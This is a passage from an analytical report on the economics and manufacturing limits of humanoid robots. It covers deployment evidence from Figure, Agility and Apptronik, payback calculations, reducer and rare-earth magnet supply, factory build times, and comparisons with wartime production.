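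The best-known opposing argument, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, is that human dexterity depends on touch signals that today's sensors can't record, so there is no such data to train robots on. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate in Cotra and Lee, summarises it this way and adds the common reply that robots may compensate with other senses, as self-driving cars do with lidar.

The results of Holson's challenges support that reply. He had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both without one. A camera on the wrist shows how the rubber fingers and the object bend, and the model can infer the force from that. Brooks's argument may still apply to tasks where a camera can't see the contact, such as finding keys in a pocket. Holson says touch sensors are far behind cameras, and are more expensive and more delicate.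 The robots were also about five times slower than a person at using the key.

The split hook shows that a skilled controller can do a great deal with a crude gripper. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the hook's user still feels forces through the arm and can usually use the other hand.

The shirt-folding comparison is a more direct test. π0.7 did as well with the industrial arms as expert operators did on their first attempts, so its control was no longer clearly worse than a person's on this task. This doesn't show how well the arms could perform, because the operators might have improved with practice, and people teleoperating a robot usually can't feel what it touches. Researchers could test the hardware's limits by letting operators practise a range of factory tasks until they stopped improving. If the operators still failed at jobs that people do easily by hand,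 better AI alone would be unlikely to make the robots succeed.

Cotra would also like to see a graph of how robot hands improve over time. She wonders whether someone could build a great hand for $100 million, which would show that the obstacle is cost rather than a lack of knowledge.

Lee accepts that hands may matter less than he first suggested. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines "to have bigger knobs". Binder expects factories to mount tools directly on robot arms. Such changes would be easiest in new factories. Robots that repair existing equipment would still have to handle screws, plugs and cables made for human fingers.

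Lee's other concern is wear. Better control would do little about it, since robots don't heal as human bodies do. DYNA's three months of folding towels is weak evidence of durability, because the period is short and towels are light.

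## Whether working robots pay for themselves

A robot that can do a job may still cost more than the person it replaces. If robots earn back their price quickly, their owners can use the savings to buy more, and lenders will be keen to finance them. Otherwise, the number in use will grow only while investors or governments are willing to cover the losses.

### Four meanings of "deployment"

Robot makers use the word "deployment" for four different things. In a demonstration, a robot does a task at a customer's site, but little depends on whether it succeeds. In a paid trial, the customer pays to find out whether the robot can do the job. In continuous production work, the robot works every shift and the factory or warehouse relies on it. In a repeat order, a customer who has seen the results orders more robots. A repeat order is usually the best evidence that the robots are worth their cost,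 because the customer knows things that outsiders don't.

To judge from outside how well a deployment is going, one would need to know:

- how many hours each robot runs
- how much it gets done compared with a person
- how many times an hour someone has to step in
- how much of the work a remote operator does
- how long it runs between repairs

Companies rarely publish these numbers. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), LinkerBot founder Alex Zhou told Bloomberg in October that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were working.

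### Figure's robots at BMW

In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its humanoids was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited task at the company's plant in South Carolina. Until March the robot had only practised, outside production hours.

According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company's Figure 02 robots placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding, working ten-hour weekday shifts during an 11-month deployment. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, they completed about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds, while the job required one every 84 seconds. The robots must therefore have either worked more slowly than required or spent over two-fifths of their running time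 waiting or stopped.

Figure aimed for its robots to place over 99 per cent of loads correctly and to need no human help, but it did not publish results for either target. It says that hardware failures were minimal and that the forearm failed most often, but not how many failures there were.

BMW Group (2026) calls this work a successful pilot. BMW pilots a new robot only after testing it in the laboratory and then under real production conditions, as the company explains in its plans for another humanoid in Leipzig. Figure 02 did production work for months, which is far more than a demonstration. But BMW has not announced an order for more robots to load sheet metal. Figure retired the model, and in June 2026 its successor started a different job at the plant, sorting parts into the order in which the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes this as a "first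 demonstration" and gives no performance figures. The new job is harder and more common in car factories, so success at it would be worth more.

### Digit in warehouses

Agility's Digit, a two-legged robot that mostly carries plastic bins called totes, has got further. The logistics company GXO tried it in late 2023. In June 2024 GXO (2024) announced a multi-year rental contract, calling it the industry's first formal commercial deployment of humanoids. GXO now plans to use Digit at two more American sites from early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). The repeat order came nearly three years after the first trial.

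The deployments are very small. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility's slides from October list three robots at GXO. Agility's Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 totes at GXO's warehouse in Georgia since 2024. At 30 seconds per tote, one full-time worker could move that many in about five months. Neither Agility nor GXO has said how many robot-hours the work took, so the robots' speed is unknown.

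GXO placed the repeat order even though its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. The new sites will start with the current Digit and later switch to the next model, so GXO seems to be betting more on future robots than on the present ones.

Agility's accounts also suggest that customers pay for little of the work its robots do. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $174,362 and sold no robots. It plans to rent out its next model, Digit v5, for $8,500 a month. At that rate, its revenue would have covered the rent of three to four robots for those six months. Yet Agility says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Unless the rent for current models is much lower, most of those hours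 probably came from trials or from work that customers paid very little for.

Agility also cites more than $300 million in orders for Digit v5. These come from one customer, which has agreed to rent 1,000 robots for three years if Agility meets certain milestones. Nexithon Technologies notes that the customer is a related party, meaning it has other ties to Agility. The customer will also receive warrants (rights to buy Agility's shares) as the robots go into use, so it could gain from the deal even if the robots saved it no money.

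### Other factories and warehouses

In November 2026 GXO signed a letter of intent with another American company, Apptronik, for up to 1,000 of its Apollo humanoids over four years. The plan depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In tests of warehouse tasks such as kitting (gathering the items that belong in a set), Apollo reached 96 per cent of the human benchmark, as 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) reports. This result is useful because published comparisons with human workers are rare, but it comes from tests, and Apollo will not start work at GXO until late 2027.

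Some Chinese results look better. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, and that it cut the time for one step in making seat belts from 18 seconds to 12.9. Xinhua reported that sewing robots from the company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with 97 per cent success, and gave an estimated payback time of 18 months. Both robots do narrow jobs, and an eight-hour trial is too short to show how a robot wears.

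McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that UBTECH's Walker robots are taking part in inspection and logistics pilots. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* that Tesla's Optimus is "logging paid hours" in Tesla's own factories. Because Tesla is both the maker and the customer, these payments don't show that anyone else would find the robot worth buying. Elon Musk hopes to sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027 but has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow".

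### The payback calculation

Binder estimates that a robot could pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes that the robot costs $30,000 and works 24 hours a day, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour and so saving $720 a day. The estimate leaves out the cost of supervision and repairs.

Suppose instead that the robot works at half human speed for 12 hours a day, that one supervisor paid $30 an hour looks after four robots, and that repairs cost $10,000 a year. These numbers are only illustrative. Each hour, the robot replaces $15 of labour and uses $7.50 of the supervisor's time, which leaves a saving of $7.50. Over a year that comes to $32,850, or $22,850 after repairs, so the robot pays for itself in about 16 months. If each supervisor could look after only two robots, supervision would cost $15 an hour, as much as the labour saved, and the robot would never pay for itself.

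In general, if supervisors and the workers they replace cost the same,

payback time in years = P ÷ [h·w·(s − 1/n) − r]

P is the robot's price, h the hours it works per year, w the hourly cost of labour, s the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's, n the number of robots per supervisor, and r the yearly repair cost. A robot working at half human speed saves money only if each supervisor can handle more than two robots.

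The following table compares both sets of assumptions with what companies and analysts have reported. The Digit figures are Agility's plans for v5.

| Input | Binder | Illustrative case | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $30,000 | About $200,000 for Digit |
| Labour cost per hour | $30 | $30 | $24–28 in American warehouses |
| Speed compared with a person | Same | Half | 96% for Apollo in tests |
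| Working time | 24 hours a day | 12 hours a day | 10-hour weekday shifts for Figure 02 |
| Robots per supervisor | No supervisor | 4 | Not published |
| Repairs and upkeep per year | None | $10,000 | About $15,000 for Digit, including software |

The prices, labour costs and upkeep come from Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the company's filings. Changing one input of the illustrative case at a time shows which of them matter most:

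| Change | Payback time |
|---|---|
| None | 16 months |
| 96% of human speed | 4 months |
| 10 robots per supervisor | 8 months |
| $15,000 a year for upkeep | 20 months |
| One shift on weekdays (2,000 hours a year) | 6 years |
| Price of $200,000 | Almost 9 years |

Supervision is the hardest input to estimate. Agility reports that Digit is about 98 per cent accurate at GXO "while on-task". If that means one tote in fifty goes wrong, a robot moving 120 totes an hour would fail 2.4 times an hour. At two minutes per failure, one person could look after about 12 robots if they rarely failed at the same time. Physical Intelligence's robots were 96.4 per cent autonomous in a trial of packing orders, which would let one person supervise up to 28 on the same assumption. Both estimates suggest that four robots per person is too pessimistic for simple, repetitive jobs. But if the supervisor has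 to be on site, a warehouse with three robots can't spread that person's wages over 12, unless they can do other work between failures.

Running time is also uncertain. McKinsey says most humanoids work for only two to four hours on a charge. Demaitre (2026), in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*, reports that Agility advertises 16 hours of operation for the current Digit and about 22 for the next. A warehouse that runs one shift will not use all 22 hours.

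A robot also has to last long enough to pay for itself. Agility assumes that Digit v5 will work for five years. Figure retired its earlier model soon after an 11-month deployment, so on the illustrative assumptions a robot like it would have been retired before earning back its price. In 2025 Agility reduced the book value of its assets, mostly robots at customers' sites, by $2.8 million. Sankar suspects that older Digits were becoming obsolete early. Rapid improvement makes this problem worse, because it gives buyers a reason to wait for the next model.

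If robots last, their payback time also determines how fast an owner can expand a fleet using only the money the robots save. An owner who spent all the savings on more robots would double the fleet in 0.69 times the payback time, or 11 months for a payback time of 16 months. If a fifth of the robots wore out each year, doubling would take about 15 months. A payback time of about a year, far longer than Binder's six weeks, would therefore be enough for the fleet to double roughly every year. These estimates hold only while wages do not fall and the owner can find enough work for all the robots.

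### What Digit would have to do

Sankar calculates that renting a Digit v5 for $8,500 a month would cost the same as employing warehouse workers if the robot worked about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts a day. This assumes that labour costs $24 to $28 an hour, including taxes and benefits. If the robot worked only a single weekday shift, it would cost about $49 an hour, nearly twice as much as a worker.

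This assumes that Digit works as fast as a person and needs no supervision. At half human speed, it would have to work about 650 hours a month, or over 21 hours a day. If every four robots also needed a supervisor, renting a half-speed Digit would never be cheaper than hiring people, even if it ran nonstop.

Agility claims that customers who buy a Digit robot recover their costs in about 1.1 years, according to an investor's online post (Paradi Lab, 2026). A buyer would pay about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. To cover these costs in 1.1 years, the robot would have to replace about $236,000 of labour a year. If that labour costs $30 an hour, the robot would have to work at human speed for over 21 hours every day. This is physically possible if the robot meets its specifications, but few warehouses could keep it that busy.

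Humanoid robots have to compete with simpler robots as well as with human workers. In Cotra and Lee, Lee points out that a simpler robot can often do 90 per cent of a job more cheaply, with a person to set down a box of parts beside it. So even a humanoid that pays for itself when it replaces a person might be a worse investment than an ordinary robot arm bolted to the floor.

Current Digits also have to work away from people, behind fences or in separate areas. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, calls safety "the biggest blocker to adoption". Digit v5 should be able to work among people, which would let it do more jobs and make it easier to fill two shifts.

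### How fast prices are falling

Humanoids vary enormously in price.

| Robot | Price |
|---|---|
| Cheapest Chinese models | Under $6,000 |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 |
| EngineAI full-size, basic edition | $26,600 |
| MATRIX-3 | About $99,000 |
| Digit v5 | About $200,000, or $8,500 a month to rent |
| 1X household robot | $499 a month to rent |

The first, third and fourth prices come from Chan, and those for the G1 and the 1X robot come from Lichtenberg. McKinsey estimates that humanoids must cost between $20,000 and $50,000 to make before they can compete with human labour in most industries. Several models already sell for less than that, but McKinsey says that Unitree's humanoids priced under $10,000 can carry almost nothing and have limited safety features. No robot on sale combines the price of a G1 with the abilities of a Digit, so a payback calculation should not assume both.

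Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030, Lichtenberg reports. Western pilot models cost $90,000 to $100,000 to make. The parts for Agility's current model cost $125,000. Agility expects the parts for its new model, Digit v5, to cost about $150,000 at launch, $75,000 once it makes 1,000 robots a year, and $30,000 at 10,000 a year.

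These forecasts imply very different rates of progress. Agility's costs would fall by 24 per cent each time output doubled between 1,000 and 10,000 robots a year. If shipments grow from about 16,000 in 2025 to the 1.2 million a year that Bank of America expects by 2030, its forecast for Chinese robots implies a fall of about 11 per cent per doubling. The average price that IDC reported fell by about a fifth in a year while shipments grew more than fivefold, or roughly 8 per cent per doubling. Only the IDC figure measures a fall that has already happened, though a change in the mix of robots could explain part of it.

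If the cost of Digit's parts fell by 24 per cent with each doubling of output, it would drop from $150,000 to $30,000 after about six doublings. At 8 per cent, it would take about 19 doublings. Agility may still be right to expect a faster fall than the industry average, because it makes so few robots that it has hardly begun to benefit from mass production. It had built about ten Digit v5 robots by November and plans to have about 800 at work in 2027.

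Someone also has to pay for the robots before costs come down. Agility pays for the robots it rents out and recovers the cost from the rent. Sankar calculates that recovering the cost of one robot takes about 21 months at the launch cost, 10 months if the parts cost $75,000, and four months if they cost $30,000. The parts for the first 1,000 robots alone would cost $150 million. Sankar thinks lenders could finance most of that, but they would want to know whether customers will renew after their three-year contract.

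### Do Starship and Waymo support Lee?

Lee cites Starship's delivery robots and Waymo's taxis as precedents for slow growth. He suspects that thin margins were part of Starship's problem, and the payback arithmetic supports him. At four miles an hour, a two-mile round trip takes half an hour, so a robot can make at most two such deliveries an hour, each for a small fee. Robots that do such low-value work will spread slowly even if they are reliable.

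That makes Starship a poor guide to industries with more to gain from automation. Collier raised this objection in the debate and suggested that the financial incentive to automate a chip factory is much stronger. Lee was not sure, because replacing the staff would save their salaries but he doubted it would make the factory's machines run much faster. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can make. If a shortage of skilled workers delays new chip factories, robots that ended the shortage would be worth far more than the wages they saved.

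Waymo is the stronger precedent, because a driverless taxi saves a full wage for every hour it carries passengers. Lee thinks building factories and getting regulatory approval will still hold Waymo back for years. Special economic zones would help only with regulatory approval.

How fast a fleet would have to grow to count against Lee depends on how his prediction is read. Annual doubling of Waymo's fleet would fit his forecast for humanoids, which allows for similar growth. The same growth would weaken his broader claim that machines in the physical world always take longer than people expect, but only if it continued after Waymo expanded beyond the cities where it is easiest to operate.

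Both precedents also involve robots that do only one job, deliveries for the sidewalk robot and driving for the robotaxi, so each company had to expand within one market. If better AI made a general-purpose robot useful, its maker could find customers for the same machine in many industries at once, which favours the fast view.

GXO's experience is closer to the case in dispute. It has tested humanoids from three makers, but three years after its first trial of Digit, it has only a handful at work. If Apptronik meets every target, GXO could add 1,000 Apollos over the next four years. That would be very fast growth, but GXO has about 150,000 employees, so it would still have only about one Apollo for every 150 of them.

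## How fast parts and factories can be added

GXO has few humanoids because they are not yet worth buying in large numbers. If a robot could do most manual work cheaply, its maker could sell as many as it could build, and the supply of parts and factories would limit how fast production grew. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast it could grow in that case. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they exclude robots that help build more robots. Their figures therefore show roughly what people could achieve without advanced AI.

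### How many robots today's parts could supply

For each part, Denain and Rivière divide the number the world makes in a year by the number in one robot. The part with the lowest result limits robot production.

At present that part is the reducer, the precision gearbox between a robot's motor and its joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer lowers the speed and increases the force enough to lift a leg. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. Planetary reducers suit heavily loaded joints, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year. At six per humanoid, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times as many as makers produced in 2025 but only about nine times the likely total for 2026.

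| Part | Purpose | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gearing for loaded joints such as thighs | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Gearing for joints such as elbows | 500,000 | – |
| Strain-wave reducers | Compact gearing for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | Measuring turning force | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
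| High-resolution encoders | Measuring the angle of a joint | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | Turning rotation into a strong push | 1.5 million | – |
| Lead screws, ball screws | Turning rotation into straight movement | 2.5 million | – |
| Motion controllers | Coordinating the motors | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | Moving the joints | 4.5 million | 10 million |

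Most other parts are plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. The supply of bearings, batteries and wiring could also support ten or even a hundred times as many robots as today.

The ceilings are too high in one respect, because they assume that one kind of robot gets the whole supply. Factory arms need reducers too. If each of the 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 had six joints and one reducer per joint, they used about 3.6 million reducers. Humanoids and quadrupeds would also compete with each other for planetary reducers. The ceilings may be too low in another respect, because public data on motors, screws and sensors is scarce, and Denain and Rivière think they have probably undercounted the supply.

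### Reducer makers and their empty capacity

Strain-wave reducers may be scarcer than the table suggests. Denain and Rivière put world output at about 12 million a year, but industry figures are much lower. The Chinese manufacturer Leaderdrive (2026) told its stock exchange that it made 433,700 in 2025. Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026) puts the company's share of the world market at about 15 per cent. If that share refers to units, the world makes about 2.9 million a year. A short stock-market report, *Harmonic Drive, JP3608600008* (2026), gives 2.41 million for 2024. Denain and Rivière may have included small or cheap gears that these figures leave out.

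A supply of 3 million strain-wave reducers a year would be enough for at most 250,000 humanoids, at 12 reducers per robot. Makers shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026. If that rate kept doubling every eight months, it would reach 250,000 a year around the end of 2027, so reducer makers would have to expand soon even without a sudden jump in demand.

Hands could make the shortage much worse. Harmonic Drive Systems, Leaderdrive's larger Japanese rival, counts about 12 powered joints in a pair of arms, at least 8 in the legs and about 15 in a single five-fingered hand, according to humanoidalpha's *Harmonic Drive Systems*. Two such hands would raise the total from about 20 joints to about 50. If every finger joint needed a strain-wave reducer, each robot would use 42 instead of 12, and 3 million reducers would supply only about 71,000 robots. Denain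 and Rivière's baseline robot has simple hands, but they estimate that complex ones could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. They also note that existing factories may not be set up to make the very small reducers that fingers need.

They doubt that this would hold back the first wave of useful robots, because warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require a full set of fingers. The success of Physical Intelligence's robots with simple grippers supports this view. But a robot that can work only with simple grippers might be unable to assemble other robots, which is the ability that matters most for an industrial explosion.

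Reducers are not especially hard to make. Their tolerances are measured in micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of chip production, and their factories need no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 if demand grows normally, which would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If there is a sudden large rise in what buyers will pay for (a demand shock), they think output could grow by a factor of 10 to 30, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

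Leaderdrive's recent decisions do not fit this forecast very well. The company can make 640,000 reducers a year, so running its existing factories at full capacity would raise output by 48 per cent from the 2025 level, not double it. In July 2026 it postponed completion of its next factory project from December 2026 to December 2028. By the end of June it had spent only 8.4 per cent of the 1.4 billion yuan (about $200 million) it had raised for the project in a share sale, according to its half-year report (Leaderdrive, 2026).

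Leaderdrive gave low use of its existing capacity as one reason for going slowly. It used 43 per cent of that capacity in 2024 and 68 per cent in 2025. The delay therefore shows that demand was too low to justify a new factory, and is weak evidence of how fast one could be built in a rush. The previous factory, designed to make 500,000 reducers a year, is a similar case. Leaderdrive received the money for it in August 2020 and had it ready in February 2024, three and a half years later, but had no capacity shortage during that time that would have given it a reason to build faster.

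The company spent about 292 million yuan (roughly $43 million) from its first share sale on that factory. Making ten million humanoids a year with 22 reducers each would take 220 million reducers, the output of 440 such factories. At the same cost per factory, the total would be about $19 billion. Investors who expected robots to do most manual work could easily raise that much. But counting parts doesn't show whether there would be enough precision machine tools to equip 440 factories, and those might be harder to get than the money.

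Another supplier, Harmonic Drive Systems, expected in late 2025 to receive 2.5 billion yen of humanoid orders in the year to March 2026, according to *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). It thought orders could double or triple the following year, which would still leave them below its earlier target of 10 billion yen. Unitree plans capacity to build 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year, I-Connect007 reports. By Denain and Rivière's count of parts, the humanoids alone would need 900,000 strain-wave reducers a year, more than Leaderdrive can make.

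Announced capacity can mislead. Yicai Global's *China's NRB, Leadshine Soar After Unveiling Humanoid Robot Part Projects* reports that the Chinese parts maker NRB plans a plant for 60 million "precision transmission sets" a year, to be built in two phases over five years. NRB expects sales of 1.6 billion yuan from the plant, or about 27 yuan ($4) a set, while a strain-wave reducer costs around $200. The sets must therefore be much simpler components, so the plan does not amount to many times the world's supply of reducers, as the 60 million figure might suggest.

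### Magnets and export licences

Most robot motors contain strong permanent magnets made with rare earths, a group of 17 metals. A humanoid needs 2 to 4 kilograms of these magnets, according to Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

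In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Elon Musk said that the resulting "magnet issue" had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025). Adamas Intelligence's *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* estimated that the 2,000 or so robots in question needed less than ten tonnes of magnets. Tesla's difficulty was getting permission to import the magnets, since there were plenty in the world.

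China's export licence requirement for dysprosium and terbium, which go into high-performance magnets, has never lapsed, as Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026) explains. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, adding five more elements and covering foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. It suspended the wider controls a month later, after a summit with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

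China and the United States have meanwhile both added restrictions. In June China imposed export controls on ten American organisations, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* expects higher costs and delays for their projects. In July the United States banned imports of new models of foreign-made humanoids, robot dogs and power inverters (Chan, 2026, *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*). American buyers can still get models that regulators had already approved, but not later ones, which will probably be cheaper.

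These disputes are a problem for the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the American government builds robots as fast as it can because it fears China. The same rivalry would give China a reason to withhold magnets and reducers. American factories would then have to develop their own supply before they could expand quickly, while Chinese factories would not have that delay. An industrial explosion might therefore start in China even if an American company had the better AI.

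The quantity of magnets becomes a problem only at much higher output. Ryan Castilloux of Adamas Intelligence told S&P Global (2026) that 10 billion humanoids would require more than 100 times the world's current magnet production. At that ratio, making 500,000 humanoids a year would use about 0.5 per cent of current production, 10 million would use about 10 per cent, and a billion would need ten times current production.

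New mines could not supply enough rare earths soon. Mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 took an average of 17.9 years to open, S&P Global found, though construction is usually only a small part of that time. Motor makers may be able to reduce their need for rare earths. Two Japanese companies, Proterial and Aichi Steel, are developing magnets without them. Buyers have a strong incentive to try these magnets because the price of the main rare-earth material used in magnets roughly doubled between July 2025 and February 2026.

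### How long factories take to build

Even with enough parts, a robot maker needs a factory to assemble them in. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build and could take 6 to 9 if cost were not a constraint. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. In the one-industry formula for growth with construction delays, the longer construction time raises the doubling time from about 1.6 years to 2.0.

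The main example given of Chinese speed is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which reportedly went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. But trial production is an early milestone. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the factory's first cars at the end of December, almost twelve months later. A robot factory might take less time because robots are smaller than cars, or more time because nobody has much experience running one.

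Converting an existing car factory could be quicker in the West. Denain and Rivière put the time at 6 to 10 months and cite Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they say switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Ford stopped making the old models there only in December 2025, four months before their report came out, and planned to launch its electric pickup in 2027, so their figure must be the planned length of the shutdown. It leaves out the time Ford needed to design the new vehicle and order equipment. A car maker switching to humanoids would also have to learn to make a new product, whereas Ford already knew how to build cars.

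AI companies have spent enormous sums on construction, so their projects are some evidence of how much time money can save. xAI said it built its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty appliance factory and brought in gas turbines on trailers, so it didn't have to put up a new building or wait for a full grid connection. Chip factories take far longer. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. A TSMC plant in Japan took a little over two and a half years. Work on both plants began before the surge in AI spending, so they are a baseline for judging later plants, not evidence that money can't speed up construction.

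Extra demand for power equipment has so far mainly lengthened queues. In 2025 American buyers typically waited more than two years for a large transformer, and makers of big gas turbines had sold most of their output for several years ahead. Like Leaderdrive, these manufacturers are cautious about expanding, because factories built for a boom may sit idle afterwards. A single company can sometimes get round a queue by finding spare equipment and buildings, as xAI did, but there would not be enough of them for a whole economy to double every year.

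### How much factory space robots need

To estimate how many factories it would take to make ten million humanoids a year, Denain and Rivière start with Agility's RoboFab. They assume that its 70,000 square feet could produce 6,000 robots a year, 40 per cent fewer than Agility's target. That is about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to a car factory's 0.1 cars. At that rate, ten million humanoids a year would need 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

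RoboFab now makes at most 500 robots a year. At that output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids would take at least 250 factories the size of the one in Texas. The discounted target is probably a better guide to mass production, because Agility has had too few orders to fill the building. But nobody has yet run a humanoid factory at close to the target's output per square foot.

Finding workers looks easier. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build the 20 factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, most without advanced skills. Agility planned to employ 500 people at RoboFab. Scaling that up by floor area gives almost 800,000 for the 20 factories, though large factories generally need fewer people per square foot. China or the United States could find even that many workers, and could train them during construction.

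### What happened when demand jumped before

Willow Run is one case of fast wartime production. Denain and Rivière collected several more and compared how quickly yearly output grew before and after each shock. The last column of the table expresses the growth after each shock as a doubling time.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time of output after |
|---|---|---|---|
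| American fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about ×1 | ×4.65 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about ×1 | ×1.7 | 16 months |

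Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build despite huge government spending. Drones that pilots steer through an onboard camera have the lowest growth in the table, but that figure understates their expansion, in which workshops with no proper factories came to make more than 2 million a year. Artillery shells are a reason for caution about the fast view, because they are far simpler than robots and governments badly wanted them, yet output took well over a year to double.

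In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They apply the same multipliers to robots. Output of quadruped robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a shock would raise this to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold. By their estimate, quadruped output would then double every 5 to 8 months, and output of drones, arms and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months.

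For humanoids, they assume that makers will be producing 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the shock arrives. That looks reasonable, since output would be slightly higher if it kept growing at its latest pace. Three years of the acceleration would then raise output to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

This result depends heavily on how fast the industry was growing beforehand. Humanoid output would already be growing about 2.5-fold a year in 2027, and the method multiplies that rate by 1.4 to 2.2. At the upper end, output would grow more than fivefold every year for three years, faster than anything in the table. If humanoid output instead grew at the rates wartime industries reached, it would rise from 200,000 a year to 1.4 million at the Soviet tank rate, 4.4 million at the fighter plane rate and 18 million at the American tank rate.

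Denain and Rivière's estimate based on parts and factories is closer to these lower figures. They think building capacity would take up much of 2028, leaving only about two years of rapid production before the end of 2030.

| Yearly rate by the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | Over 20 million |
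| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Humanoids and quadrupeds probably can't both reach the top of their plausible ranges. Ten million humanoids would need 60 million planetary reducers, and 15 million quadrupeds, with four each, would need another 60 million. The total is 40 times current output, but the most optimistic forecast for reducers is a 30-fold increase.

Forecasts that don't assume a breakthrough are much lower. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a projection of 500,000 humanoids in 2030, and sources in the magnet industry told Argus Media to expect 890,000. Output above 1.5 million well before 2030 would be a sign of unusually strong demand.

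### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches a far higher number by comparing the weight of cars and robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each weigh 135 billion kilograms. If car factories could produce half that weight in humanoid robots of about 80 kilograms each, they would make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that output might take less than five years, though it could take much longer. Converting only half the car factories would still give around half a billion robots a year.

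That is at least 100 times Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030. Part of the difference is that Todd allows five years and they allow three. If production of 10 million humanoids a year grew for two more years as fast as wartime fighter plane production did, it would reach about 78 million a year, which would still leave a gap of more than tenfold.

Most of the remaining difference comes from Todd converting car production to robot production by weight. At 0.1 cars per square foot a year, the world's car assembly plants have roughly 900 million square feet of floor. At Denain and Rivière's density for humanoids, that floor would produce about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Todd in effect assumes that a humanoid needs about a tenth as much factory space as a car because it contains about a tenth as much material, while Denain and Rivière assume that it needs about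 the same amount.

Neither assumption has much evidence behind it, but there are good reasons to doubt that factory space shrinks in proportion to weight. A humanoid has dozens of powered joints, and workers or machines have to fit, wire and calibrate each one. In the discussion of Todd's estimate on the forum LessWrong, *Once robots can do physical jobs*, one commenter suggested that a kilogram of robot might need twice as much processing as a kilogram of car. Todd accepted this but replied that a factor of two would not change an estimate meant to be right only to within a factor of ten. The floor-space comparison suggests that the true factor is about ten, which would change the estimate.

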